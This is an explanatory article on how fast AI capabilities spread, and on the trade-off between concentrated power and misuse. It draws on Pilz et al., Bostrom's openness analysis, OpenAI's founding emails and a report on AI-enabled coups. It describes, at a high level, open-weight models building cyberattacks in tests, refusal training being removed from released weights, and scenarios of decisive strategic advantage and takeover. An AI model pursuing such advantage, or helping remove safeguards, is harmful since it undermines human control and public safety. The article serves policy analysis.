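# AI power concentration, AI proliferation and the speed at which capabilities spread

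## What diffusion speed is and which risks it is said to trade off

When a company builds an AI system with a new capability, others get the same capability some time later, because a rival trains its own version, somebody publishes a comparable system for anyone to download, or the first company sells access. People who work on AI policy call this spread diffusion, and they have argued since at least 2015 about how fast it should happen. Some worry that slow diffusion would leave one company or government with systems nobody else can match, while others worry that fast diffusion would let anyone with a grudge download a system that can hack as well as an expert.

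Plenty of people worry about both, and they have to deal with the following argument.

1. After one developer reaches a new AI capability, others obtain it after a delay, and developers and governments can lengthen or shorten that delay.
2. A long delay leaves one actor far ahead of everyone else, perhaps far enough to gain power that nobody can check.
3. A short delay puts dangerous tools within reach of many people, and some of them will misuse the tools.
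4. A short delay also multiplies the developers who would have to join any agreement on safety, and an agreement with many parties is harder to reach and harder to keep.
5. So anything that lowers the risk of concentrated power raises the risks of misuse and failed agreement, and the other way round.

Each step is plausible on its own. If the conclusion is right, no delay avoids both dangers, and it makes sense to look for the one that minimizes their combined harm. Researchers have built formal models of delayed release to look for it.

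But the conclusion follows only if "delay" means the same thing throughout the argument, which isn't obvious. It could mean the time before a rival laboratory catches up or the time before a member of the public can download the system. The argument also shifts from a lead in time to a lead in capability. How large a capability lead a year's head start provides depends on how fast AI developers are advancing.

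### Lag, gap and the two risks

The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to a particular group, such as rival developers, network defenders, or the general public. The group has to be specified because the same capability reaches different groups at different times. For example, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an October 2025 estimate that downloadable models were about three months behind the best systems on average. An August 2025 finding on the list is that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the best systems.

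The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than a follower's at one moment. Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months and that a follower trails by *L* months. Then

gap = 2^(*L*/*d*)

A follower four months behind the leader is half as capable if capabilities double every four months, but only a sixteenth as capable if they double every month. On a logarithmic scale, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the pace of progress. This is why people who expect AI systems to speed up AI research are not much reassured by a short lag.

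Real measurements of ability rarely double so neatly, since most are points on an index, but the lag in time and the gap in ability still differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models as of June 2026 on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark scores. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. The lag was 3.4 months and the gap was nine points, and nobody could work out the gap from the lag without knowing how quickly the leading models' scores had been rising.

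Power concentration is a state in which one person, company or government controls so much AI capability that others can no longer check it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Both depend on the gap between the leader's systems and everyone else's, so the lag matters only through its effect on that gap.

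Proliferation is the diffusion of a dangerous capability to actors who might misuse it or handle it carelessly. The risk depends mostly on how capable their tools are in absolute terms, not on how far those tools trail the leading model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per browser release. The existence of a better model at a leading laboratory does little to protect someone with an unpatched browser. A longer lag behind the leader would delay attackers' access to such a tool.

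The risk of power concentration depends on relative ability, while the risk from proliferation depends mainly on absolute ability. The two can still trade off against each other, but whether they do depends on how the capability spreads.

### How a capability gets from one developer to the rest

The slowest way for a rival to obtain a capability is to build it, which means buying or renting chips, hiring skilled people and training its own system. Published research makes this much cheaper, because the rival can skip the experiments that failed. When AI laboratories published their methods in full, a new technique could reach everyone at about the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how far this openness had declined. OpenAI gave details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost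 none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to the paper, techniques still spread through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies.

Releasing open weights spreads capabilities much faster. A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some benefits: users can keep their data at home, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on something that no supplier can change or withdraw. But once the weights are released, the developer can't recall the model, monitor what people do with the copies or ban a user, and people who hold the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

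Developers of open-weight models can still choose when to release the weights. The research firm RedMonk found that the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights has generally grown, according to a summary in the Japanese trade outlet @IT, *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but waited 96 days to publish those of Llama 3.1. The reasons for waiting have also shifted from safety reviews towards commercial judgement.

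Paid access lets more people use a model without giving them a copy of it. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and get answers. Restricted access is a narrower version that admits only users the developer has vetted. In both cases the developer can watch for misuse and cut users off, which appeals to people who worry about proliferation.

This protection is incomplete because of distillation, in which someone sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. A customer can use this to get a model that behaves much like the product and needs no subscription. @IT reports that developers who object have tended to complain of breaches of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights.

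Capabilities can also spread through theft. Pilz and colleagues write that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might break into a leading developer and steal the weights of its best model. A successful thief would get that model's capabilities without the usual lag.

These channels affect the two risks very differently. Selling access to a million customers makes a capability widely available but leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, because the seller can cut off any customer. It may even increase the seller's power if customers come to depend on the capability. Theft by one hostile government creates a rival almost as strong as the leader, but gives nothing to petty criminals as long as the government keeps the weights to itself. Releasing the weights of a frontier model fits the five-step argument best, because it both reduces the leader's advantage and makes the model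 permanently available to everyone.

Capabilities that spread through one channel can then spread through another. People can use paid access to a model to distill it, the distilled model can be released with open weights, and stolen weights can leak again. A policy that relies on keeping the channels separate will probably work less well over time.

### Pilz, Heim and Brown on who gets a capability, and when

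Capabilities would still spread even if nobody published, sold or stole anything, because training keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues give two examples. The cost of training a system to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

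They split the causes in two. Chips deliver more operations for each dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Write *i* for the money a developer invests in computing, *b* for the number of operations the money buys, and *p* for the performance of the trained model, meaning some hard measurement such as its error on a test set. Then

*b* = f_h(*i*)

*p* = f_a(*b*)

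where f_h stands for the price performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. Put one into the other and the result is

*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)) = f_c(*i*)

The three researchers call the combined function f_c "compute investment efficiency". Hardware and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance next year than this year. For any given *i*, f_c is greater at time *t*+1 than at time *t*.

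That improvement has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, for rich and poor developers alike. Most discussion of diffusion focuses on access, but the paper stresses that both effects have the same cause and occur together.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three types of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as a big company adding AI features to its products, spend substantial amounts without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. In the example, a "Capability X" appears in any model whose performance passes a threshold, which at first nobody can reach. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can reach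 it, and for a while no one else has X. The secondary actor gets there after a second round, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X and may have found a Capability Y that no one else has.

If a training run costs $100 million today and efficiency triples every year, the same performance will cost a ninth as much after two years, or about $11 million. If efficiency instead rises sixfold a year, it will cost one thirty-sixth as much, or about $2.8 million. The slower rate is about what the old prices imply. GPT-3's price fell tenfold in two years, which is a little over threefold a year, and the ImageNet price fell a little under fourfold a year.

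If the leader keeps spending $100 million, then after two years it gets what would have cost $900 million at the start with threefold yearly gains, or $3.6 billion with sixfold gains. A follower with a budget of $11 million gains by the same factor, so it still trains with about a ninth of the leader's effective computing.

What has changed between the two cases is the lag. Suppose efficiency gains act like a multiplier *g* on everybody's budget each year. A follower then reaches the leader's old performance after

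*L* = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(*g*)

years. For a budget ratio of nine, this gives two years when *g* is 3 and about fifteen months when *g* is 6. Diffusion has sped up by nine months, dangerous capabilities reach the small actor that much sooner, and the ratio between the leader and the follower has not moved at all.

This counts against the five-step argument, which assumes that faster diffusion makes misuse easier and power less concentrated. General progress in chips and algorithms makes misuse easier, but it doesn't weaken the leader or close the gap between leader and follower. That gap closes when the follower finds more money or the leader gives up its weights or methods. There is therefore reason to doubt that cheaper training will by itself break up a monopoly at the frontier.

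Pilz and colleagues drop the example's simplifying assumptions one by one. The example assumes that everyone's investment stays constant, but AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest developers were doubling their spending on training every two years. One such doubling would turn the leader's ninefold advantage in the example into an eighteenfold one. The example also assumes that everyone benefits equally from new efficiency, but leading developers keep their best algorithms secret and some design their own chips. If AI systems become good enough to improve chips and algorithms themselves, the owner of the best systems could pull away even faster. However, followers can narrow the gap without training everything from scratch, by buying access, downloading weights or stealing them.

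Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough test of how much these shortcuts matter. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and the margins of error overlap. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing that OpenAI did, although it labels the OpenAI figure speculative. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an elevenfold saving should take more than two years. If it grows sixfold each year, the saving should take about sixteen months, but the two releases were less than six months apart. Algorithms may have improved much faster than the old rates suggest, the index may overstate Kimi K2.5's capabilities, or Moonshot may have gained a good deal of knowledge through the other channels. All three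 probably contributed. Falling training costs alone seem to be a poor guide to how quickly a well-funded follower catches up.

A leader's advantage can also stop mattering when performance nears its maximum, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the budget can improve on it by less than one percentage point. Near a ceiling, small actors catch up and the gap shrinks, even if nobody decides to share anything. But Pilz and colleagues point out that early leaders may have locked in their customers by then, and that a slight edge can bring outsized rewards in zero-sum contests such as trading or litigation. Struggles for political and military power seem much more like litigation than like reading digits, so even a modest gap could be worrying.

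The large investor's persistent lead can help against misuse, because the investor normally reaches a dangerous capability before criminals do. It can then use its stronger model for defence, for instance by finding flaws in software before a weaker model can exploit them. Whether this works depends on the technology and on how much time the investor has before criminals catch up, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may be offence-dominant, meaning that attack takes far fewer resources than defence. In their example, a very good protein model still can't find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one, so the leader's better model protects nobody.

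Because of the access effect, a policy with a fixed-capability target, such as keeping one particular ability out of criminal hands, gets cheaper for outsiders to defeat every year, so enforcement has to reach ever smaller budgets. A frontier target moves with the best systems and concerns only the few developers who can afford to build them. This partly answers the worry about too many parties to an agreement, since an agreement about the newest capabilities might need only a handful of signatures, while one about three-year-old capabilities would need hundreds. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the large investors alone can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, because new dangers tend to appear in their systems first.

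### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at 93 days on 3 December 2026 (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). On cyber tasks alone, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months that October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

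The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends almost as much on the method as on the models. Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, though the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release and then drops suddenly, so a single reading can mislead by a month or more. The lag also depends on the country. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

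Epoch AI avoids the sawtooth by averaging the lag over every day in its period. It also uses a lenient test for catching up. Because its scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times on resampled data, and it counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher raises the average lag from four months to six. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

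The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI mentions the same pattern and suspects that makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for public tests. If that is right, the popular figure of three or four months understates the lag on work that no benchmark covers.

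The cyber figures matter most to the five-step argument because they measure a plainly dangerous capability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that take an expert, and on simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, and got about as far into the 32-step network as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so these results suggest the lag had narrowed. The followers also cost less. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro,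 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that it had seen in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon did so in one respect. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its researchers reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so its report should be read with some caution. But the US standards institute NIST also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and put it around four months behind the leading American systems (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex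 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

Figures in the same article show both the access effect and the performance effect. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, so it had very nearly caught up with the old frontier. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complicated attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but a lag of a few months can evidently mean a very large gap in performance.

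All these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This matters little for the risk of misuse, which depends on when an attacker gets the tool, but a great deal for the risk of concentrated power. A company that wanted to use its lead against everyone else would use its best system, which it might never have released or even announced.

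## The founding of OpenAI and Bostrom's analysis of openness, 2015–2017

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, so he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. In the email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk was also worried about Google, whose parent company owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes him as writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

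OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit research company, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording may have been more cautious. A repost dated the next day, *OpenAI wants to ensure artificial intelligence becomes an "extension of individual human wills"* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), ends the phrase with "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's own page now lacks that condition.

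Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, because then no person or small group could have an AI superpower. Levy asked whether openness would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong. He also said that OpenAI's work would be open source even if it surpassed human intelligence. Bostrom later cited Musk's remark about sharing AI widely in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* as one of OpenAI's stated motives.

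If Musk and Altman were right, spreading AI widely would protect people from both misuse and monopoly, so there was no trade-off between the two risks. But good users may be unable to contain bad ones if AI gives attackers an advantage over defenders.

### Alexander's reply and the hard takeoff

The blogger Scott Alexander responded within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were too worried about a Dr. Evil using a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more able than any human, because he expected that nobody would be able to control one. He was more worried about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins unless Dr. Good has a head start. Dr. Good might get one if the best researchers join him, but if he publishes his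 results, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the tests and turn on his own AI first.

This argument depends on AI becoming powerful suddenly, which Alexander calls a hard takeoff. His example is an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture, by February 1. He points out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He suspects that AI researchers need to find only a few basic principles, and that further progress will then come from more computing power. In a takeoff this fast, safety tests on the cow-level system would be poor evidence about the system a month later.

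Alexander acknowledges that the argument also requires AI to be hard to control and safe AI to take longer to build than unsafe AI. If AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, he expects many people to have roughly equal AIs, and he agrees that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense in that world.

Even there he doubts that concentrated power is much of a danger. People once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments can break up monopolies and regulate anyone who uses AI to exploit others. A company could overpower the US government only if its AI became stronger than the military before officials noticed, which would itself be a hard takeoff.

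This half of the essay is less convincing. Alexander relies on the government to restrain everyone else and has little to say about officials who use AI to escape restraint themselves, which is a serious concern in later work on AI-enabled coups. He also focuses on how bad the outcomes would be rather than how likely they are. Human extinction is worse than rule by the founders of Google, but that ranking alone can't settle whether to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction for a much lower risk of tyranny.

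Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the public should demand transparency and oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. He approached takeoff speed by asking what computing resources the first human-level AI would need, whereas Alexander's story simply gives Dr. Amoral a supercomputer.

Alexander's essay had more influence inside OpenAI than the public statements suggested. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis sent it to Musk and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarized the essay's hard-takeoff argument for his colleagues and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, not that OpenAI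 had to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the moment. Musk answered "Yup". The emails appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

### The kinds of openness in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom published the first version of his analysis as an Oxford technical report, Bostrom (2016), and the final version in *Global Policy* in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He treats openness as several separate choices, and a developer can be more or less open in each. The following table gives his assessments in terms of the leader's margin over its rivals.

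| What the developer shares | Effect on the leader's margin | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Shrinks it, because rivals can use the work directly | Good in the near term, probably harmful close to advanced AI |
| Science, such as algorithms and insights | Shrinks it, though copying an idea takes time | The same |
| Data | Shrinks it if the data helps general research, but many data sets suit only one application | Much like science and code, with added privacy problems |
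| Safety techniques | Very little, unless they reveal how to build the system | Good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Gives rivals no technical help, but may make them race harder | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Almost none | Generally good |

When Bostrom says "openness" without qualification, he means promptly releasing source code and freely publishing scientific ideas. He favors it in the short term because free software lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. In the longer term, a rule forcing every company to share might reduce investment in research, because companies would lose the profits from their discoveries. If a single laboratory chose to be open, that would probably speed up progress, and he expects faster progress to be beneficial for some time.

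Bostrom's view changes when he considers AI at or beyond human level. He then sees two problems as most important. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good.

### Why a smaller lead cuts both ways

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. More of them can therefore build something close to the best system, and the leader has a smaller margin.

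If making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the AI is otherwise finished, a developer with an eight-month lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would finish four months behind a rival that skipped it. With enough competitors near the frontier, Bostrom expects at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a larger group finds it harder to agree that nobody will.

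Safety measures can also reduce an AI's performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A hundredfold handicap is about 6.6 doublings, so if AI speed doubled every four months, accepting it would use up a lead of about 27 months. Only a developer very far ahead could accept that, and perhaps only until someone found a safety method that slowed the AI less.

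The same small margin makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits of AI, which Musk and Altman wanted to prevent. A leader that would lose its lead by stopping for six months also can't easily dominate everyone else. This is the clearest case for a trade-off between the dangers of concentration and proliferation, though the danger from proliferation here is careless development by rivals, not misuse by criminals.

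The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, he defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead, and a lead of that length would probably be decisive only if AI improved very quickly.

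The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use it to create a singleton, which Bostrom defines as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A world dictatorship and a democratic world government would both be singletons. Someone could therefore want a singleton while opposing a small group taking control of the future, and openness makes both outcomes less likely.

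Bostrom wants some form of global coordination because advanced technology may favour offence over defence. He imagines a cheap engineered microbe that could wreck the natural environment and would be too expensive to protect against. If each actor able to make the microbe had an independent 1% chance of releasing it in a given year, the probability of a release that year would be about 5% with five actors and over 99% with 500. This argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI.

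### When openness helps a small group win

Openness doesn't always make a small group less likely to take control. If computing power is the bottleneck, shared algorithms favour whoever can buy the most chips, usually existing governments and large companies. But if everyone has enough computing power and only an idea is missing, a small group might find it and take control.

Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. Each researcher finds any particular key idea at a rate *r* per year, and building the AI requires *k* such ideas. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds a given idea with probability

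*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

and builds the AI with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* researchers who pool their results, the probability of finding a given idea is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*)

and the probability of success is *q*^*k*.

If *ry* = 0.1 and the project needs three ideas, a group of 20 succeeds about 65% of the time and a loner less than 0.1% of the time. Twenty loners who don't share anything have a combined chance of under 2%. If openness has already supplied two of the three ideas, the group has an 86% chance of finding the last one. Each loner has about a 10% chance, and the twenty loners together have the same 86% chance as the group.

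If AI research is open, someone with few resources might win a race that a large laboratory would nearly always win if research were closed. If AI then takes off suddenly, that person could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In that case, openness would have made capture by a small group more likely and left less time for safety work. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether hardware or ideas will be the bottleneck, and he is uncertain how openness would affect existing powers.

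He is also sceptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species. AIs made from the same published code might share the same flaw, so they could all fail together. And a balance of power can break down if one side makes a breakthrough, especially without a state strong enough to enforce the law on all the AIs.

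### Sharing safety methods and goals

A good safety technique helps every developer who uses it, including careless ones, without making their AI more capable. Publishing it makes AI easier to build safely and leaves the race between developers about as close as before. Bostrom therefore favours publishing such techniques, provided that they don't reveal too much about how to build the AI itself.

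Bostrom also wants outsiders to check developers' safety work. A developer who overestimates an AI's capabilities will soon find out, because the AI will fail at its tasks. Overconfidence about safety can last much longer, so independent criticism of safety work is especially useful.

Openness about goals can change developers' incentives. A company that expects to share in the benefits even if a rival wins has less reason to take risks to win. Bostrom suggests that rivals could own stock in one another, run joint research projects or pledge to develop advanced AI only for the common good. These measures could make a close race less dangerous without requiring one developer to become dominant first.

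Openness about capabilities is harder to assess. It helps governments and the public prepare, but a developer who learns that a rival is close behind may cut corners. In a simple model that Bostrom built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, greater transparency about capabilities makes the control problem less likely to be solved in time, even when it reveals no technical information.

### Present people and future generations

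How much a person should favour openness also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and that superintelligence might greatly reduce the death rate. A view that strongly favours people alive now supports openness because it may bring those benefits sooner and makes ordinary people more likely to get a share. A future civilization's resources could be so enormous that even a small share would be worth far more to someone than none, while a huge share might be only slightly better than a small one.

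As a rough illustration, if superintelligence ended all deaths, developing it a year earlier would save about 1% of the people now alive. Someone who counted only those people's deaths might therefore accept up to one percentage point of additional extinction risk to gain that year. Someone who gave future generations equal weight would consider that far too much risk, because extinction would eliminate all of them, while a year's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of a long future.

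For people who take the second view, Bostrom tentatively judges the net effect of a closer race to be negative. But open science many years before advanced AI may do little harm, since everyone would have learned the information by then anyway. He also considers starting open and closing later, which Sutskever had privately proposed. This policy keeps the early benefits of openness, but it loses much of its value as protection against monopoly because a developer who can close whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share advanced AI.

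### Krakovna's compromise

In August 2016 the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna tried to turn these distinctions into a policy in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016). She rejected both complete secrecy and complete openness, and distinguished strategic from technical information. Developers, she argued, should be open about strategic matters such as their goals, forecasts and ethics boards. Among technical information, she thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from a paper.

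She didn't want developers to hide all their code, though. They could publish the objective function, which specifies a system's goal, and withhold the optimization code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the objective reflected society's values. She admitted that nobody could easily verify how much a company was sharing, and proposed that the leading companies write joint guidelines.

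The technical half of the compromise has held up poorly. A modern language model learns most of its behaviour from data, so publishing its training objective would tell the public little about its values. Papers can also help rivals more than Krakovna expected. In a January 2018 email, a correspondent whose name is masked told Musk that companies could re-implement published advances almost immediately (copied from OpenAI's disclosures by sdan, 2024). The correspondent thought that computing power would decide the race, and that OpenAI's open research might just be helping Google "for free".

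### OpenAI closes, and partly reopens

OpenAI's leaders had come to a similar conclusion about computing. According to OpenAI (2024), they realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the board in a new for-profit company. The others refused because they thought giving one person absolute control would betray the mission. Musk left in February 2018.

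On an early mission page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private if there were safety concerns. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the company would help them raise capital and distribute AGI's benefits. In 2023 OpenAI was secretive about GPT-4.

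In February 2023, Musk complained that a non-profit he had named for open source had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023). Altman and Microsoft's chief executive disputed that description. Musk sued the following year, and OpenAI published Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that Musk had never expected the company to open-source AGI (Fortune, 2024). The emails support OpenAI on this point, but they are hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Levy in public.

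OpenAI now says it spreads the benefits of AI through its products, including a free version that hundreds of millions of people use. This is a much weaker safeguard against monopoly than the one Musk and Altman described in 2015, because OpenAI can withdraw access whenever it wants. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It did not release the weights of GPT-5, its stronger model from the same month.

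### What holds without a sudden breakthrough

Much of Bostrom's analysis still applies if AI improves gradually. A developer who stops to do safety work still loses ground in a close race, but might only have a bad year and a chance to catch up, whereas coming second after a hard takeoff might mean losing all influence over the future. Developers can also learn from the failures of weaker systems, which Dr. Good has no time to do in Alexander's scenario.

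OpenAI's founders may have contributed to the race they feared. According to *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI gave DeepMind a credible close competitor and, by sharing its results, made it easier for others to join the race. This argument depends on there being competition, but not on a sudden takeoff.

The prospect of world domination depends much more on speed. In a response included in KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies normally spread before a small group can use them to dominate everyone. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A six-month lead would give the team that advantage only if AI productivity doubled about every two weeks. By the same reasoning, an organization with $100 billion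 would need only a hundredfold increase, or a doubling about once a month, which is still extremely fast but much less far-fetched. And a group that took over an existing state wouldn't have to outcompete the world from scratch.

It looks much less likely than it did in 2016 that someone could build powerful AI in a garage. That scenario depended on a final insight that would make ordinary computers enough, but OpenAI found that progress required enormous amounts of computing power. If progress does require that much, publishing algorithms mostly helps other rich organizations. They might check the leader's power, but that is far from giving everyone AI.

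Bostrom's list doesn't include model weights, which complicate his analysis. Someone who downloads a trained model gets the results of the developer's computing as well as its algorithms, so releasing weights can narrow the gap more than publishing code would. It also avoids part of the credibility problem he describes, because the developer can't take the model back. But each release covers only one model, so OpenAI's releases in 2025 did not oblige it to release the next one.

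## AI-enabled coups and the danger of exclusive access

Taking over an existing state requires a much smaller lead than outcompeting the whole world. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how someone might do it with AI in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025. They argue that one person could take over even an established democracy by controlling AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. They worry most about the heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers.

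Much of the danger of an AI-enabled coup comes from other people not having similar AI. If everybody had it, Davidson and colleagues think a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because different actors could keep one another in check. Their report is the most detailed case against slow diffusion, although it doesn't recommend giving everyone every AI capability.

### Why plotters have needed other people

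Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

A coup plotter doesn't need the support of most of the army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson explains why with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers are so keen to avoid fighting their own side that they back whoever they expect to win. A general with a tenth of the army can seize the radio station and a few important buildings, then announce that the other generals support him. If nobody contradicts him, the rest of the army may go along even if they preferred the old government. Keeping power can be harder. Davidson mentions a military regime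 in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how the country was doing.

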